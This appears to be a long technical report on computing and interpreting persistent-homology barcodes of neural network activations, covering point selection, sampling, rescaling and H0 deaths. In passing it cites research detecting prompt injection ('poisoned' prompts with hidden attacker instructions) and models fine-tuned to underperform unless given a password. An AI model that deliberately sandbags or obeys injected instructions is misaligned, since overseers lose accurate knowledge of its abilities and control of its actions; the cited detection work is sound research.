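# Persistent homology of neural network activations: computing and interpreting barcodes of components and loops

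## What persistent homology records about a set of activations

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for describing the shape of a finite set of points. It takes the distance between every two points and returns a list of intervals. Each interval gives the range of distances over which a separate piece or a hole exists when all points within that distance of each other are joined. Researchers have used the method on proteins, photographs and recordings from animal brains, and since about 2018 on artificial neural networks. For a neural network, the points can be its internal states as it processes different inputs, and the intervals describe how those states lie relative to one another.

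### From a layer to a cloud of points

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. From here on, an activation is the whole vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). If the layer produces 4,096 numbers, an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) instead uses the word for the output of a single neuron.

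Running a network on a few hundred inputs and keeping the vector from the same layer each time gives a point cloud, which is a finite set of activations with a distance between every two of them. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how language models change during fine-tuning. They gave each model 250 prompts per condition and kept the final token's vector at five evenly spaced layers, so each condition and layer gave a cloud of 250 points.

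Persistent homology uses only the 31,125 pairwise distances between the points in such a cloud. It discards the topics and order of the prompts and the identity of the neurons. If these matter to the interpretation, the analyst has to add them back afterwards.

### Components, loops and complexes

Homology is the part of topology that counts holes by dimension. It counts connected components, or separate pieces, in dimension zero, loops in dimension one, and enclosed voids, like the inside of a balloon, in dimension two. These counts are the Betti numbers, written β₀, β₁, β₂. Carlsson (2009), in *Topology and Data*, illustrates them with capital letters. "A" and "B" are each in one piece, so β₀ is 1 for both, but "A" has one loop and "B" has two. Bending or stretching the letters doesn't change these counts. Two loops around the same hole count once, because one can slide onto the other.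 A loop around a filled patch doesn't count.

By itself, a set of 250 points has 250 components and no loops, so its homology gives only the number of points. To capture more structure, researchers usually join the points into a simplicial complex, a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives that includes every face of each member. If it includes a triangle, for example, it also includes the triangle's three edges. Most work on activations uses the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε, which joins every two points at most ε apart, then fills in every triangle, tetrahedron and so on whose edges are all present. This complex depends only on pairwise distances, and a computer can store it as a graph, which is an advantage when the points have thousands of dimensions.

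### A noisy ring as the scale grows

Suppose sixty points lie unevenly spaced near a ring. At ε = 0 there are sixty components. As ε rises, close neighbours join into short arcs, which merge into longer ones. Sometimes four or five points surround a small hole, creating a tiny loop that fills almost at once. Eventually an edge bridges the last break in the ring, completing a loop around it that persists over a wide range of ε. This loop ends when ε is large enough that three points spread about evenly round the ring all lie within ε of one another. Their triangle enters the complex and, together with the smaller triangles already lining the ring, covers the hole. From then on the complex has one component and no lasting loop. When ε reaches the largest distance between any two points, the complex is a single simplex.

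Often no single ε shows the true shape. Carlsson draws a ring like this one at two scales, using growing balls instead of edges. At the smaller scale β₁ is three, counting the ring and two gaps left by patchy sampling. At the larger scale both gaps have closed but a new one has opened elsewhere, so β₁ is two. The correct value is one, for the ring's loop, which is the only loop present at both scales. Persistent homology makes this comparison across scales systematic.

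Raising ε adds edges and never removes any, so each complex is contained in the next. This nested sequence is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. The nesting makes it possible to track a particular component or loop across scales instead of only counting how many exist at each scale. The birth of a component or loop is the scale at which it first appears, its death is the scale at which it disappears, and its persistence is death minus birth.

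- An H0 bar is the interval for a component. Every point is there from the start, so (leaving aside duplicate points) every H0 bar begins at 0 and ends when its component merges with another. One bar never ends, since something always remains.
- An H1 bar is the interval for a loop. It begins when the last edge closes the loop and ends when triangles fill it.

A barcode is the collection of all bars in one homology dimension. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point whose coordinates are its birth and death, so longer bars lie farther from the diagonal. For the sixty points, the H0 barcode has 59 finite bars and one infinite bar, and the H1 barcode has one long bar and perhaps a few very short ones.

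The number of bars that a vertical line through the barcode crosses at any ε equals the Betti number at that scale. As Ghrist stresses in *Barcodes*, the barcode holds more information than the list of Betti numbers. If β₁ equals one at every scale from 2 to 8, a single loop may have lasted the whole way, or a series of brief loops may each have opened just as the previous one filled. The Betti numbers are the same in both cases, but the barcode shows one long bar in the first and several short bars in the second.

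Researchers usually read long bars as real structure and short ones as noise. Carlsson is more careful than many later users. He notes that what counts as short or long depends heavily on the problem, and that the division may sometimes be a false one because the shape is of interest at every scale.

For a classifier, components are easy to interpret because they show how inputs form groups and at what distance those groups merge. *HOLE* (2025), a visualisation tool for activations, relies on H0 for this reason. It argues that a loop describes the shape of a single class's cloud and is therefore irrelevant to whether classes separate. That is fair for separation, but a loop can also run through many classes. The LessWrong post *Topological data analysis and mechanistic interpretability* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found features for the days of the week and the months of the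 year arranged in circles inside language models. Such a loop shows how the classes are arranged relative to each other, and an analysis limited to H0 would miss it.

### What ε measures

Throughout this report, ε is the maximum distance at which two points count as joined. *Topological Steering* (2026), which compares harmful and harmless activation clouds, follows the same convention, as does Ghrist. Others use the radius of equal balls growing around the points, and two balls touch when the radius is half the distance between their points. Carlsson's article uses a distance for Vietoris–Rips complexes and a radius for Čech complexes, in which a triangle appears only when three balls share a common point. The founding paper, *Topological Persistence and Simplification* by Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian (2002), uses the squared radius.

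Software varies in the same way. Running an unfamiliar program on two points 10 apart shows which convention it uses. The one finite H0 death is 10 if the program reports full distance, 5 if it reports radius, and 25 if it reports squared radius. Halving every value leaves the ratio of death to birth unchanged, but squaring every value also squares the ratio, so a loop that dies at twice its birth scale has a ratio of four.

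The Vietoris–Rips complex and the union of balls can also differ slightly in shape. Three points within ε of one another always form a filled triangle in the complex, while balls of radius ε/2 around them can leave a gap. The complex can also contain holes that the union of balls lacks. Ghrist gives a bound, due to Vin de Silva, for points in Euclidean space. A hole that survives while ε grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) corresponds to an actual hole in the union of balls. A shorter-lived loop may be an artefact of the construction, and even a longer-lived one can result from chance placement of the points.

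### Where the method came from

Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian announced persistent homology in 2000, two years before the journal version. They wanted a principled way to simplify shapes built from points in three-dimensional space, so they classed each topological change as feature or noise by its lifetime and gave a fast algorithm for computing lifetimes. In *Persistent Homology*, Edelsbrunner and Morozov (2012) credit related earlier work to Patrizio Frosini and collaborators, whose 1990 formalism is equivalent to the H0 case, and to Vanessa Robins, who studied the homology of sampled spaces in 1999. After the 2000 announcement, Carlsson and Zomorodian extended the algebra and the algorithm beyond three dimensions, which was necessary for applying the method to activations.

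Carlsson's wider aim was to treat data as a sample from an unknown shape and identify that shape. The best-known example uses high-contrast patches of photographs, three pixels by three, each represented as a vector of nine brightness values. The densest part of the cloud formed by these vectors gave one long H1 bar, indicating a loop. The patches along the loop were light-to-dark edges that rotated gradually through every orientation.

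*Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson, 2018) applied the same analysis to image networks. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, collected the 6,400 nine-number filters of the first layers and kept the densest 1,920. The barcode again showed one component and one long loop of rotating edges. Those points were weights, which are fixed once training ends. Work on activations came a little later. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) followed data through a network layer by layer and found that its topology tends to get simpler, with the smallest Betti numbers at the output. Ballester and colleagues reported in 2023 that more topological papers had studied internal representations and activations than any other aspect of neural networks. Current work studies language models.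 *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026), for example, follows the topology of GPT-type models across depth and training.

### Other barcodes from the same network

The phrase "topology of a neural network" can refer to several different objects, and paper titles rarely make clear which one is meant. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) studies graphs of neurons rather than a cloud of activations. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton fed a network one image and built a graph with the neurons as vertices, so each image produced its own barcode. The strength of each edge was the size of the weight multiplied by the activation passing along it, and edges entered the filtration from strongest to weakest. They studied only components because the meaning of holes in such a graph was "less clear". *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution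 Detection* (2025) also uses activation graphs, to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) belongs to a separate line of work that builds graphs from attention, the weights with which a language model lets one token draw on another.

| Object | What the vertices are | What joins them | What one barcode describes |
|---|---|---|---|
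| Cloud of activations | inputs or tokens | distance between activations | a set of inputs, at one layer |
| Cloud of weights | filters | distance between filters | what training produced |
| Weight graph | neurons | size of the weight | one trained network |
| Activation graph | neurons | size of weight times activation | one input |
| Attention graph | tokens of one text | attention weight | one text |

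Findings from one row do not necessarily apply to another. A loop in a cloud of activations is a circular arrangement of inputs, whereas a loop in an activation graph is a closed circuit of connections between neurons. From here on, this report covers only clouds of activations.

### The promise, and three questions for any result

Persistent homology is attractive because it summarizes nonlinear shape. Standard linear tools describe a cloud by how much it spreads in each direction. A ring and a disc can have exactly the same spread in every direction, but their H1 barcodes clearly differ. The method also doesn't need meaningful axes. Carlsson argues that the coordinates in which data arrive are often not natural in any sense, and this may well be true of individual neurons. Rotating or shifting the whole cloud preserves every Euclidean distance, and therefore every bar. However, stretching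 one axis changes those distances and so can change the barcode, even though topology proper ignores stretching. According to the LessWrong post, which otherwise favours topological methods, applying them directly to a language model's raw weights or activations yields limited insight.

Bar lengths depend on the scale of the activations as well as their shape. Doubling every activation doubles every birth and death value without changing the shape. *Topological Steering* treats features with larger persistence as more structurally meaningful, which is reasonable within one point cloud. Between two clouds, longer bars may mean only that one cloud is more spread out.

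Random points also produce loops, so we can tell whether a long bar is more than noise only by comparing it with bars from random data. Carlsson describes an early test of this kind on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The experimenters took the five most active neurons in each ten-second stretch and counted their firings in 200 short time bins, giving 200 points in five dimensions. Circles and spheres were the most common shapes. In simulations of neurons firing at random, the probability of a bar longer than 30 per cent of the point cloud's diameter was below 0.005.

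A loop can pass the test against noise and still have no known interpretation, as the macaque result did. The experimenters looked for a bodily rhythm that might have caused the circles but found no sign of one, and Carlsson wrote that the nature of the phenomenon was not yet understood. By contrast, in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) analysed publicly available recordings of mice viewing stimuli at many closely spaced rotations, found a circle in the population activity, and established that it encodes the angle of rotation. Similarly, *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* cites work that found a circle in the activity of the cells that track which way an animal's head points. But even a circle that matches an angle might be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. In an artificial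 network, one can test this by moving an activation along the loop and checking whether the output changes to match.

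## Choosing the points: which activations, how many, and how to rescale them

Before computing a barcode, an analyst must decide what counts as a point, which prompts to run, how many points to keep and how to measure distance. Each decision changes what a component or loop means, and some can add or remove bars by themselves.

### What one point stands for

Most studies of language models use one point per prompt, the activation of its last token, so the point cloud shows how the prompts lie relative to one another. In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) chose it for a similar reason in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, which compares clean prompts with "poisoned" ones containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

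The result can depend on which tokens are used. When *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* rebuilt its clouds from the last 16 tokens of each prompt, the differences between fine-tuning objectives became much weaker. The paper concludes that the signal is at the final token, but the extra tokens may also have obscured it by adding variation within each prompt. The prompts' endings also matter, because if they all end with the same punctuation mark, their last tokens enter the network as identical vectors and become different only as attention brings in information from the earlier text.

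A second kind of cloud consists of all the tokens of a single prompt, so each prompt has its own barcode. Jiang, Imani and colleagues (2026) used such clouds in *The Topology of Ill-Posed Questions* to detect questions that are ambiguous, contradictory or missing context. They kept the activation of every prompt token at every layer, because a single pooled vector discards how the tokens lie relative to one another. They hypothesized that an unresolved meaning leaves groups of tokens far apart, which would show in the H0 bars. For each layer they computed the mean bar length, the evenness of the lengths and the share of the total length in the five longest bars, then trained a classifier on these numbers from all layers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, average accuracy over three models was 78.9%, against 67.4% for the strongest baselines. A revised version used seven statistics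 from one layer and tested eight models, seven of them new to the study. It scored 78.6, against 75.5 for a classifier using seven selected neurons, on a measure that weights both classes equally.

The revised version pairs each ambiguous question with a clarified one, which is usually longer. A longer prompt gives more points, and more points generally mean shorter H0 bars. Part of the classifier's success could therefore come from prompt length, and the revised version has no baseline that uses length alone.

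Whether a model's representations appear to grow more alike with depth can depend on whether the point cloud contains last tokens from different prompts or tokens from the same prompt. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of last tokens from different prompts. It stayed near 0.2 across layers in Llama and Mistral models and near 0.8 in Pythia. For tokens of the same prompt, the paper cites work by Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that similarity rises with depth in Llama.

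The points can also come from the model's parameters, which requires no prompts. The rows of the embedding matrix are the starting vectors that a model looks up for each token in its vocabulary, and their barcode describes how the vocabulary is arranged before the model uses any context. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) cites a study by Jakubowski, Gasic and Zibrowius that links singular points in a space of word embeddings to words with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder can also supply the points. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If those directions are the points, a loop is a circular arrangement of learned features. Fay and colleagues warn that such dictionaries are tied to one model's weights, which makes comparison between models unreliable.

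Less common designs use parts of the network as points. In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues made each neuron a point in the plane, with its values in two layers as coordinates. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes each attention head a point by flattening its attention weights into one vector. Loops in these clouds describe how neurons or heads are arranged, not how prompts are.

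### Which prompts to run

A loop can appear in the barcode only if the prompts go all the way round it. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly on a circle of radius 1, and the analyst runs one prompt per day. The distance between neighbouring days is 0.87, between days two steps apart 1.56, and between days three steps apart 1.95. The H1 barcode has one bar, from 0.87 to 1.95. If the analyst leaves out Sunday, the loop closes only when the edge between Saturday and Monday appears at 1.56, so the bar runs from 1.56 to 1.95 and loses almost two thirds of its length. If Saturday is missing as well, the edge between Friday and Monday appears at 1.95, the same distance at which triangles fill the loop. The barcode then has no H1 bar, although the model's arrangement of the week hasn't changed.

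If the prompts mention only Monday to Friday, running a hundred more of them won't help reveal a loop through the days of the week, because they only add points to the same five clusters. For a variable with a fixed set of values, the prompts have to include every value. For a continuous variable, such as an angle or a time of day, they should cover the range at even intervals, because the widest gap around the ring largely determines the loop's birth. A missing loop is weak evidence against a circular representation unless the analyst can show that the prompts covered the circle.

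Prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the variable of interest, such as length, topic and format, and any such difference between two conditions can change the barcode. Poisoned prompts, for example, contain an extra instruction that clean ones lack. Fay and colleagues also studied models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. This comparison is better controlled, because the same questions can be used in both conditions with only the password added.

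### How many points to keep

Adding points changes a barcode even when the underlying shape stays the same. Every new point adds an H0 bar, and the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks. If the cloud fills a region of dimension d, this distance is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points. Doubling n halves the distance along a curve but reduces it by only about 7% in ten dimensions.

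In *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) measured how sample size affects the barcodes of image classifiers. Świder treated each class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as a separate cloud and computed barcodes from 50 to 500 images in steps of 25. In an early layer of the VGG19 network, the number of voids (bars of dimension two) was about the same with 500 images as with 200 or fewer. In late layers, the numbers of loops and voids rose steeply with sample size. A comparison of bar counts between a 100-image test set and a 500-image training set would therefore mostly reflect the sizes of the sets. Świder advises comparing only clouds with equal numbers of points.

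Świder also hoped to find a sample size beyond which the barcode settles, and measured the bottleneck distance from each smaller sample's barcode to the 500-image barcode. This distance is roughly the largest shift that any bar needs when the two barcodes are matched as closely as possible. For loops and voids in a late layer, it fell slightly until about 250 images, then stayed level even with 95% of the images included, and dropped to zero only at 500, where the two barcodes are identical. This is probably because a few isolated points control the bars that shift most.

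Averages over many bars are steadier. Fay and colleagues used 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations for each condition and reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. In a separate check on layer 16 of the Mistral 7B model, the separation between clean and poisoned subsamples grew with subsample size but was nearly the same at 1,000 and 1,500 points. This supports using about 1,000 points for that comparison, but it doesn't show that the longest loop has stabilized or that the number of bars has stopped growing.

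Subsampling is often unavoidable because the computation needed for H1 grows steeply with the number of points. A random subsample keeps dense regions dense and can miss sparse ones. Repeated subsampling shows how much the barcode varies, but subsamples from a small cloud overlap heavily. Two random subsamples of 160 points from the same 250 share about 102 on average, so they don't count as independent samples in a statistical test.

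The alternative is to choose landmark points, usually by starting with any point and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This covers sparse stretches of a loop well, but it also picks up every outlier early and evens out the density, which distorts the H0 bars. Let r be the largest distance from any discarded point to its nearest landmark. A stability theorem that Jiang and colleagues use in their proofs implies that no birth or death moves by more than 2r, and that only bars of length 4r or less can appear or vanish. If r is 1, a loop with a bar from 3 to 9 must survive, with its birth between 1 and 5 and its death between 7 and 11. The same bound holds for a random subsample, but choosing landmarks this way usually gives a smaller r and therefore a tighter bound.

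### Outliers

An outlier far from the other points adds one long H0 bar and usually has little effect on H1. A stray point inside a loop is more harmful because it can shorten the loop's H1 bar. For example, a densely sampled ring of radius 1 gives an H1 bar that dies at about 1.73, the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the ring. With one extra point at the centre, the bar dies at 1, because at that scale the centre is connected to every point of the ring and the resulting triangles fill the hole.

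To see how often outliers matter in practice, Świder removed them with the Local Outlier Factor, which flags points whose surroundings are much sparser than those of their neighbours. In convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, the method found few or no outliers, and removing them barely changed the average bottleneck distances. But in the Vision Transformer, whose design is closer to that of language models, it found about ten outliers per 500 images in the first two blocks, almost none in blocks 7 and 8, and more than 50 for some classes in block 11.

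The thesis concludes in its abstract that removing outliers has little impact, but the comparisons behind this come from convolutional networks, which had few outliers to remove. For transformers, it is safer to compute the barcode both with and without outliers. Removing outliers also leaves point clouds of unequal size, so it should come before sampling the clouds down to equal size.

### Rescaling and the choice of distance

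| Operation | Effect on Euclidean distances | What the barcode no longer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cloud's mean | none | nothing |
| Divide all distances by their median | all change by one factor | overall size of the cloud |
| Divide each activation by its length | they depend only on angles | lengths of the activations |
| Standardise each coordinate across the cloud | every coordinate has equal weight on average | differences in spread between coordinates |
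| Keep only the leading principal components | they shrink or stay the same | directions with little variance |

Clouds from different models usually need some rescaling. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives average magnitudes of about 457 for the input embeddings of T5-large and 4.3 for those of RoBERTa-large. Without rescaling, bars from T5-large would be around a hundred times longer, regardless of the clouds' shapes. Dividing each cloud's distances by their median removes this difference in scale without changing the shape. It also hides any real difference in spread, so the results should include the median.

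Dividing each activation by its length is a stronger step, because it moves every point onto the unit sphere. There, the squared Euclidean distance between two points is exactly twice their cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The two distances therefore rank all pairs in the same order and give the same bars, except that the endpoints have different values. A bar from 0.4 to 1.2 in Euclidean distance runs from 0.08 to 0.72 in cosine distance, so its ratio of death to birth rises from 3 to 9.

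*Chaos in reason* (2026) favours cosine measures for language models because the model normalises vector length away. This is a good argument, since each layer's input is a normalised copy of the activation. But length still affects later layers, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised activation, and the longer that activation is, the less the addition can turn it. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance also changes when the activations are centred. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1.

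"Standardising" can mean two different operations. Świder rescaled each activation so that its own coordinates had mean zero and variance one, which is close to dividing the activation by its length. Standardising across the cloud instead rescales each coordinate to have mean zero and variance one over all the points. This can amplify coordinates that are almost entirely noise.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Jiang and colleagues kept only the leading directions, arguing that the full space is unnecessary and can amplify noise. But this can discard a real loop if the loop has little variance. For example, a ring of radius 1 has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two axes. If ten other directions each have a variance of 4, the first ten components contain none of the ring.

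To compare clouds, the analyst should fit any standardisation or projection once, on common data, and apply it unchanged to all of them. Fitting each cloud separately can erase a difference between them or create one. Jiang and colleagues fit one projection per layer on the training questions. Some analysts replace the distances between points with distances built from a nearest-neighbour graph, mainly to limit the effect of high-dimensional noise.

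### A few very large coordinates

Euclidean distance squares the difference in each coordinate before adding, so one large difference can outweigh thousands of small ones. If two activations with 4,096 coordinates differ by 60 in one coordinate and by 0.1 in each of the others, the large difference contributes 3,600 to the squared distance and the other 4,095 together contribute about 41. The distance is 60.3, and 98.9% of its square comes from a single coordinate.

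A third activation, C, equals A in the large coordinate and differs from it by 0.3 in every other coordinate. C is 19.2 from A, which makes it nearer to A than B is, although B is three times closer on the other 4,095 coordinates (6.4 against 19.2). If the large coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 across the cloud and the others have 0.2, then after standardising B is 32 from A and C is 96. This reverses the order and changes any barcode built on these distances.

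Language models have a few activation coordinates with values far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the standard definition of a "massive activation", a single value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) counted between five and ten massive coordinates in each of four models, with largest values from 280 to 3,920. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations are concentrated at a single token position and barely change from input to input.

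*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that massive activations often sit on the first token, a full stop or a newline, and that the activation vector of one such token can be far longer than all the rest. In a cloud made from a single prompt, this token is an extreme outlier. If it lies 1,000 away from 19 other tokens whose H0 bars are about 10 long, it raises the mean bar length from 10 to about 62. The analyst has to decide whether to drop it. Clouds made from the last token of each prompt mostly avoid the problem, but if only some prompts end in a full stop, this difference in punctuation could split the cloud into two components.

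How much these coordinates affect distances depends on how they vary. A large value that is the same for every point cancels out of Euclidean distance but pushes all cosine similarities towards one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied both effects in four language models, using tokens from Wikipedia articles. When they removed the three highest-variance coordinates out of 768 in layer 9 of GPT-2, the new Euclidean distances explained 0.2% of the variance in the old ones. A few coordinates also dominated cosine similarity, so switching to cosine does not solve the problem. Standardising each coordinate helped, and brought similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

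More recent figures are lower. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five held about 19%. Each coordinate contributes twice its variance to the average squared distance between points, so these percentages are also shares of that distance. The share varies enough between models that it is worth measuring in each cloud, which takes one line of code.

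Deleting the large coordinates is harder to justify than reweighting them. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't dominate the model's predictions, which suggests that deleting them would lose little. But *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the most critical coordinate of Qwen-3-8B cuts performance by 51.3% on average. If standardising changes the barcode greatly, both barcodes belong in the results.

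### What to report

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* sets a good example by saving the random seed, model revision and software versions alongside the activations. For someone else to reproduce a barcode, a report should state:

- the model and its exact revision, any fine-tuning, and the numerical precision (in the common bfloat16 format, values between 512 and 1,024 come in steps of 4);
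- the layer, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the activation comes from before or after normalisation;
- the token position, the prompt template, and whether the first token stayed in;
- the prompts or their source, the number per condition, and how they cover the variable of interest;
- the number of points in each cloud, the subsampling or landmark rule, the number of draws and the seed;
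- the outlier rule and how many points it removed from each cloud;
- every rescaling step in order, with the data used to fit it and the number of principal components kept;
- the distance, its median, and the share of the average squared distance due to the largest coordinates;
- the software, the highest homology dimension, any maximum scale or minimum bar length, and whether ε is a full distance or a radius (Świder, for instance, joins points up to 2ε apart).

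## Computing the zero-dimensional barcode and reading its deaths

Once the analyst has fixed the points and the distance between them, the H0 barcode takes little work. Since every H0 bar begins at 0, its length equals its death, and the n − 1 finite deaths of a cloud of n points contain everything the barcode records. (Duplicate points give deaths at 0, and some programs leave out bars of zero length, so the printed list can be shorter.)

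The H0 deaths can be informative on their own. In *Persistence landscape velocity*, Belchí and Statuto (2026) located the critical point of a chain of quantum spins by measuring how fast the H0 deaths change as a magnetic field grows. An earlier analysis of the same chain had used H1 for one of its two boundary conditions.

### Merging points in order of distance

To find the deaths, the analyst sorts all the pairwise distances and goes through them from shortest to longest. If a pair of points lies in two different components, the components merge and the analyst records the distance as a death. If the points already share a component, the edge between them doesn't change H0, although it may create a loop. After n − 1 merges, one component is left, and the analyst can ignore the remaining distances.

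Checking whether two points share a component has to be fast, because even a few hundred points have tens of thousands of pairs. The usual data structure for this is union-find. Each point stores a pointer to a point in its component, and following the pointers from any point in the component leads to the same root. Two points share a component exactly when they have the same root, and pointing one root at the other merges their components. If the smaller component always joins the larger, and each search shortens the path it followed, a check takes nearly constant time.

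Take five points in the plane: A(0, 0), B(1, 0), C(0, 2), D(6, 0) and E(6, 1.5).

| Pair | Distance | Death | Components afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} |
| D, E | 1.5 | 1.5 | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} |
| A, C | 2 | 2 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
| B, C | 2.24 | none, already together | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
| B, D | 5 | 5 | {A, B, C, D, E} |

The other five distances, from 5.22 to 6.32, do not affect the barcode, which has finite deaths at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 and one infinite bar. The mean finite death is 2.375.

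The four edges that caused a death, AB, DE, AC and BD, connect all five points without forming a closed circuit, so they form a spanning tree. It is the minimum spanning tree, the one with the smallest total length (9.5), because the procedure above is Kruskal's algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) uses an exchange argument to prove that the deaths correspond to the tree's edge lengths. If a spanning tree leaves out the shortest edge between two groups of points, adding that edge creates a circuit, and removing a longer edge of the circuit between the same groups makes the tree shorter. The paper measures scale by ball radius, so its deaths are half the edge lengths. When several distances are equal, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree, but they all have the same list of edge lengths.

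The deaths are also the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest points. *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) describes the union-find routine as a single-linkage algorithm. An analyst can therefore check the deaths from a topology program against the merge heights from any standard clustering library.

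For large clouds, Prim's algorithm avoids the sorting. It grows one tree from a single starting point, always adding the outside point nearest to the tree, and ends with the same edge lengths. It can also compute distances as needed instead of storing them all, which takes about 400 megabytes for the 50 million distances between 10,000 points. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) calls the merging procedure in the table Prim's algorithm.

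### What makes the deaths longer or shorter

Deaths depend on the cloud's overall spread, so doubling every coordinate in the example doubles them to 2, 3, 4 and 10. Local density matters as much. The shortest edge leaving a point belongs to the minimum spanning tree (if no two distances are equal), and each such edge is the shortest for at most two points. So more than half of the finite deaths in any cloud are distances from some point to its nearest neighbour. In the example, three of the four finite deaths are such distances, namely the lengths of AB, AC and DE.

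The effect of sample size and dimension follows from a theorem about random points. In 1959 Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley worked out how the length of the shortest tour through n random points grows with n. Steele (1988), in *Growth Rates of Euclidean Minimal Spanning Trees With Power Weighted Edges*, proved a corresponding result for spanning trees. Suppose the points are independent draws from a density f on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, with d at least 2. As n grows, the total length of the tree approaches

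c · n^((d−1)/d) · ∫ f(x)^((d−1)/d) dx,

where c depends only on d. Dividing by the number of edges shows that the mean death shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), just as nearest-neighbour distances do. The same rate applies to points on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a larger space, so the d that counts is the dimension of the data's own shape, its intrinsic dimension. The length of an activation vector is only an upper limit on it.

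| d | Doubling n shortens the mean death by | Factor by which n must grow to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 4 |
| 5 | 13% | 32 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3.4% | about 1 million |

If one cloud has 250 points and another has 200, the larger one should have deaths about 11% shorter when d is 2, but only about 1% shorter when d is 20. Unequal sample sizes are therefore a serious problem for H0 deaths mainly in low-dimensional clouds. Noise can make a cloud that looks like a thin sheet at large scales fill many dimensions at small scales. As n rises, the tree's edges shrink to the size of the noise and the effective d goes up.

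The integral in Steele's formula accounts for density. It equals 1 for points spread evenly over a unit square. If half of them move to a separate patch one tenth as wide, it drops to 0.78, so the mean death falls by 22%. This average combines two opposite changes. Deaths in the original square are about 41% larger because it now has half as many points, while deaths in the patch are about a seventh of their old size.

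### Clusters, outliers and chains

In the five-point example, three deaths lie between 1 and 2 and the fourth is 5. For 2 ≤ ε < 5, there are two components, {A, B, C} and {D, E}. More generally, k well-separated clusters produce k − 1 large finite deaths, and the rest are much smaller. To recover the clusters, the analyst looks for a wide gap in the sorted deaths and cuts every tree edge whose length lies above the gap.

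The deaths don't determine how many points lie on each side of a cut. Five points on a line at 0, 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5 have the same barcode, with deaths 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, but here the last death joins a single outlier to the other four points. Even when n points are spread uniformly at random, the ratio of the longest edge to the average edge grows with n, and the longest edge usually connects one remote point to the rest. A late death is evidence of a cluster only if both merging components contain a fair number of points.

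Chains have the opposite effect and hide clusters. Suppose four more points lie between B and D, at (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 0). Five deaths at 1 then replace the death at 5, leaving six deaths at 1, one at 1.5 and one at 2, with no sign of two groups. In a cloud of activations, a few prompts that fall between two topics can form such a chain. One remedy is to remove points in sparse regions and recompute the barcode. Another is to use a distance adjusted for local density, which *HOLE* offers as an option.

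Adding the chain also halves the mean death, from 2.375 to 1.19, although the total length of the tree is still 9.5. A strong separation can also have little effect on the mean. For example, 250 points in two tight clusters might have 248 deaths of 1 and one of 50. Their mean death is 1.20, the same as for a cloud without clusters in which every death is 1.2. Researchers use the mean death, among other statistics, to compare clean and adversarial prompts, which a later section covers, but the median and the few largest deaths should accompany it.

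Two models can also agree on which points merge while disagreeing about the distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models have more similar representations. They passed the same samples through vision and language models and counted the spanning-tree edges each pair of models shared. To correct for chance, they repeated the count with one model's samples shuffled, taking the best pair of layers each time. The corrected overlap generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the lengths of shared edges to match, the overlap fell and the trend flattened as the requirement became stricter.

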